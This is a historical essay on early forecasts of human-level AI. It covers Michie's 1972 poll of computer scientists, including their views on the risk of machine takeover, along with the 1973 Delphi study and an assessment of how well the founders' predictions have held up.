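Fredkin, Minsky, Simon and Good were unusual in saying publicly that machines would overtake people. According to Muehlhauser, the great majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of when a human-level machine might arrive. He thinks there may have been many doubters who had less reason than the optimists to write about the subject. If so, the surviving forecasts give a misleading picture of the field.

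Opinion varied. At the 1961 panel discussion where Minsky made his bets on the IBM 704, Claude Shannon described a chart that his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, had drawn of the scientists working with computers. Moore put those who thought of computers as "merely glorified slide rules" on the far right, those who thought computers were already close to thinking on the far left, and Shannon "a little left of center". The chart would be a better guide to the field than any interview, but it may be lost. In the same discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had begun by admitting that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted".

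### Michie's poll

Muehlhauser knows of only one survey before 2005 that asked experts when a human-level machine would arrive. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported its results in Nature. Donald Michie had known Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and was now working on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. In the 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how long it would be before a computer showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

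| Expected wait | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* interprets the same poll a little differently, concluding that almost nobody expected a human-level machine within twenty years. The disagreement is probably over the answer "20 years", which could mean "within twenty years" or "in about twenty years". On either reading, no more than about a quarter of respondents expected such a machine by the early 1990s.

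Simon's deadline was 1980 or 1985, and Minsky's was about 1992. In 1970 Good expected a machine far beyond human level by about 1994. All three were more optimistic than most of the people in Michie's poll. But the poll came twelve years after Simon's forecast and five years after Minsky's, and researchers may have become more cautious in the meantime. A poll in 1960 might have produced dates much closer to Simon's. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973, but optimism did not fade in every laboratory at once. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, and said the problems looked harder when he joined it a few years later.

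Less than two years before the poll, Darrach reported in *Life* that "give us 15 years" was a common answer among AI researchers. That can't have been the usual opinion in the whole field if only 27 per cent expected a human-level machine within twenty years, but it may have been common in the few American laboratories he contacted.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that Michie's respondents do not look especially optimistic, because almost three-quarters of their predictions had not yet failed. The fifty-year mark has since passed, in 2022, and few people would say that a machine had the intelligence of an adult human by then. The only predictions that have still not failed are those of the 42 per cent who expected a wait of more than fifty years. Their answer had no upper limit, so it could fail only if such a machine arrived within fifty years.

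### To the Moon and to the tobacconist

Michie's article suggests why a researcher could be pleased with the field's progress and still expect a long wait. He listed seven things that even a primitive intelligent system should be able to do, including forming a model of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan fails and learning general lessons from experience. Each already existed in some experimental program, and he thought that complete working models "at the most primitive level" were not far off. He did not estimate how long it would take to get from there to near-human ability, which he treated as a separate question. Researchers least understood the ability he considered most important, drawing general conclusions from particular cases.

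Michie did not count the Apollo spacecraft's computer as intelligent, although it could get astronauts to the Moon and back, because a few equations described its whole world and programmers had prepared a routine for every probable situation. Going down to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, and something unexpected could happen at any point. He wrote that people underestimate such errands because a lifetime of unnoticed practice has made everyone a "Grandmaster" at them.

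*Life* had told readers that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without help. Michie reported that building a vehicle able to explore Mars by itself would first require a ten-year programme of research into machine intelligence.

### The risk of takeover

In 1972 Michie also asked his respondents about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Turing's and Good's concern about machines taking control was therefore not eccentric, although Simon's and Minsky's dates were unusually early.

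Michie did not say how many people skipped the question, and their views could change the result a great deal. Suppose 50 of the 67 answered and 25 of them saw more than a negligible risk. If the other 17 skipped the question because they thought it silly, the true share was 25 out of 67, or 37 per cent. If they skipped it because they were worried but did not want to say so, it was 42 out of 67, or 63 per cent. "Substantial" is also vague, since one person might use it for a 5 per cent risk and another for a 50 per cent risk.

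Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than make it wither. This is compatible with their answers about takeover, because a person can expect a technology to be beneficial and still see a serious chance of disaster, as Good did. Michie reported no questions about war or the Soviet Union, so we cannot tell from the poll whether ordinary researchers connected machine takeover with the Cold War.

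In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to consider threats to humanity from machines with human-comparable intelligence. Michie, who attended, afterwards described in Nature a danger that could arise without human-level machines. Networks of computers would come to run a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and would eventually make some of the decisions. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Butler's treatise-writer had feared the same kind of dependence. As precautions, Michie suggested procedures for auditing programs, programs that could analyse other programs, and programs that taught people how to use intelligent systems.

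*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, says the participants put off any action until the technology was more advanced, arguing that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. The history calls this disingenuous, because they were speculating themselves and had funding to protect. The charge has some merit, since Michie published his own speculations eight months later, while the British government was considering a critical report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. That report led the government to end support for the field at all but two universities. But Michie also described the meeting as an early stage of a study that would take years, so he may have sincerely thought the group knew too little to recommend much.

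### How much 67 answers can prove

If Michie's 67 respondents had been a random sample of a large field, the usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 27 per cent who expected a human-level machine within twenty years, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 38 per cent. But nothing in Michie's article suggests that the sample was random. AI Impacts points out that the article barely describes the method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. People willing to answer questions about intelligent machines may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do, and the margin of error does not account for that.

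As Muehlhauser notes, the respondents don't seem to have indicated how confident they were. Someone who answered "50 years" might have been nearly certain, or might have seen a one-in-five chance that the machine would come within 20 years. Michie offered the results only as "samples of subjective opinion" because he thought nobody had an objective basis for predicting progress.

The poll is therefore good evidence that specialists disagreed widely about dates and that quite a few took the possibility of machine takeover seriously, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

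### Products and their dangers

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues listed products that AI might lead to, and asked experts in the field when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The experts also judged whether each product's possible uses and consequences were likely and desirable. The researchers wrote that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought. Two of the four worked at Lockheed, the aerospace company, and two at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was built.

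They used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented for long-range forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. This keeps a famous or forceful person from dominating the discussion. But it also encourages people to move towards the average, so experts may agree in the last round only because they don't want to stand out.

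The products included systems for retrieving information, recognising voices, translating languages, identifying people and diagnosing illness, as well as self-driving cars and robot servants, according to Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a law firm's blog post. The post also lists eight applications that the study considered potentially dangerous:

- automated inquiry systems
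- automated monitoring
- automated identification
- mobile robots
- cybernetic animals and people
- computer psychiatry
- robot tutors
- household robots

The post names a harm for each, such as censorship, loss of privacy or killer robots. But it is humorous and mixes in modern examples, so some of these harms may be the blogger's own ideas. It does say the researchers worried that household robots might harm children's emotional development.

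Nearly all these harms come from what governments, companies or parents might do with a machine, and none involves a machine taking control. This doesn't contradict Michie's poll, because the study considered one product at a time and so found dangers specific to particular products, while Michie's respondents were asked directly about takeover. The study also isn't separate evidence about when human-level machines would arrive, because its figures on that subject appear to be those from the poll Michie reported.

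### The individual forecasts

The table puts the founders' forecasts in order, with their outcomes as of October 2026.

| Made | Who | Forecast | Implied date | Strength of wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A machine often passes for a person in a five-minute test | About 2000 | Stated belief | Late, but chatbots can now do it |
| About 1951 | Turing | Machines take control | None | Expected, given an assumption | Has not happened |
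| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Flat prediction | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Guess, with a condition | Missed |
| 1960 | Licklider | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | 1975–2465 | "10 or 500" years after a five-year start | Too vague to fail yet |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Flat prediction | Missed |
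| 1961 | Minsky | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | Within "our lifetime" | "May" | Not before he died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | An explosion in science | 1978 | Guess | Missed |
| 1963 | Shannon | Machines get smarter than people and start to take over | A long way off, if ever | Doubtful | Has not happened |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
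| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1992 | "I am convinced" | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Central date with a margin | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Certain, but he denied saying it | Missed |
| 1977 | McCarthy | Human-level AI | 1982–2477 | "Five to 500 years" | Too vague to fail yet |

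Every forecast of general machine intelligence with a deadline before 2000 failed. Most of those that have not failed had either no date or a range of centuries, so Licklider and McCarthy deserve little credit for avoiding failure. McCarthy did at least explain why his range was so wide. He said in 1977 that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

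The strength of the wording matters when a forecast fails. One standard way to score a forecast is to take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result, so that lower scores are better. If Good meant 60 per cent by "more probable than not" in 1965, his failed forecast would score 0.6², or 0.36, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. Simon gave no sign of doubt in 1960, so his score would be close to 1, the worst possible.

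The failed forecasts are also less damning than their number suggests, because they were not independent. Good made four of them, and most of the others depended on the same belief, that researchers already had the main ideas they needed. According to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had faith that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. If they had been right, a chess champion and a human-level machine would have arrived at about the same time. But when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it could do nothing except play chess.

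### Did the experts know anything?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of past AI predictions and found little sign of expertise in them. If they are right, an AI researcher's date for a human-level machine deserves hardly more weight than anyone else's. This is plausible, because writing programs gives researchers no practice at predicting events decades away, and they may not live long enough to learn whether their forecasts were right.

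Their conclusion depends on the collection, and Muehlhauser found serious problems with it. He sorted a version that contained 65 forecasts:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s.
- 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.
- The rest came from other people. Muehlhauser gives their number as 29, but this must be a slip for 19 if the total is right.

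About 70 per cent of the forecasts came from three groups, and many of the people in them knew one another or read one another's work. The contractors who collected the forecasts worked for an organisation that one of the futurists had co-founded. With different connections, they might have found quite different forecasts. The contractors also took much of the material from secondary sources, which Muehlhauser often found inaccurate.

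The biggest problem in judging the founders of AI is the small number of early forecasts. Five are far too few to show whether the first generation knew more than outsiders, and the collection has only three from 1971 to 1992. Most of the analysis covers people who wrote long after Simon and Good. Many of the dates these later forecasters gave are still in the future, so nobody can yet check whether the experts among them were more accurate. Even if experts and laymen give similar dates, the laymen may have got theirs from the experts.

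*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a way of classifying predictions and examines five well-known cases in detail, including the Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's attack on the field. This allows a much closer look at the reasoning, but five famous predictions cannot show what was typical.

Muehlhauser mainly argues that the early hype was real but that later writers have exaggerated it. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources for many predictions. His best example is the *Life* interview, which later writers repeated as Minsky's forecast although he had denied it. He also argues that companies in the boom of the early 1980s were excited about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task. One such program helped the Digital Equipment Corporation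 configure customers' orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Few people at the time claimed that expert systems would lead to a human-level machine within a few decades. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 to warn of what might follow if expectations rose too high.

He is less convincing about Simon. He doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast was about a human-level machine, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would "technologically" be able to do all the work, which is a forecast of at least human-level ability.

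Muehlhauser's study was also short and, as he says, not systematic. Parts of it depend on his guesses about what he would have thought at the time. For example, he thinks that after more than forty hours of study in the 1960s he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce rather than Simon and Minsky. But knowing how the argument ended makes it easy to pick the right side, and he admits that he can't be sure.

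Muehlhauser and Armstrong's group both think Dreyfus was right about a good deal, although Muehlhauser had expected to find his criticism poor. Muehlhauser argues that when Dreyfus wrote that "digital computers" could not do something, he usually meant computers programmed with the methods of the time. Read this way, Deep Blue and modern AI count less against Dreyfus, though a reader in 1965 could easily have taken him literally. Dreyfus's record also supports Armstrong and Sotala, since he was a philosopher and judged the field's prospects better than some of its founders did.

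### The position in October 2026

Computers can now do many of the things that the founders and their colleagues predicted. They play chess far better than any person, prove new theorems, compose music that people enjoy, translate between languages and transcribe speech. They can pass as human to many people in a five-minute typed conversation. They also read handwriting quickly. Minsky bet in 1961 that the IBM 704 would eventually do this, but Muehlhauser notes that an ordinary smartphone of 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Minsky was right that computers could learn to read handwriting, but he seems to have greatly underestimated how much computing power the harder tasks would need.

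Most of the products in the 1973 study exist too. Aird & Berlis claims that all of them do "to one extent or another", but this overstates the progress on household robots, since a machine that vacuums the floor does only a small part of a servant's work.

It is harder to say when machines will match people at everything, partly because the answer depends on how a match is defined. Simon's phrase "any work a man can do", for example, could mean the work of an average man or of the best man in each job.

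Researchers still survey experts on the future of AI, as Michie did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers chose prominent people whom policymakers were likely to consult. They wanted to summarise expert views clearly because they thought "anecdote and speculation" dominated the discussion of AI. Michie had found no objective basis for forecasts in 1973, and the organisers still saw "high levels of uncertainty" more than fifty years later.

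The panel's members are chosen for their prominence, so the panel cannot show whether less prominent researchers agree with them. Michie's poll may not have had this weakness.
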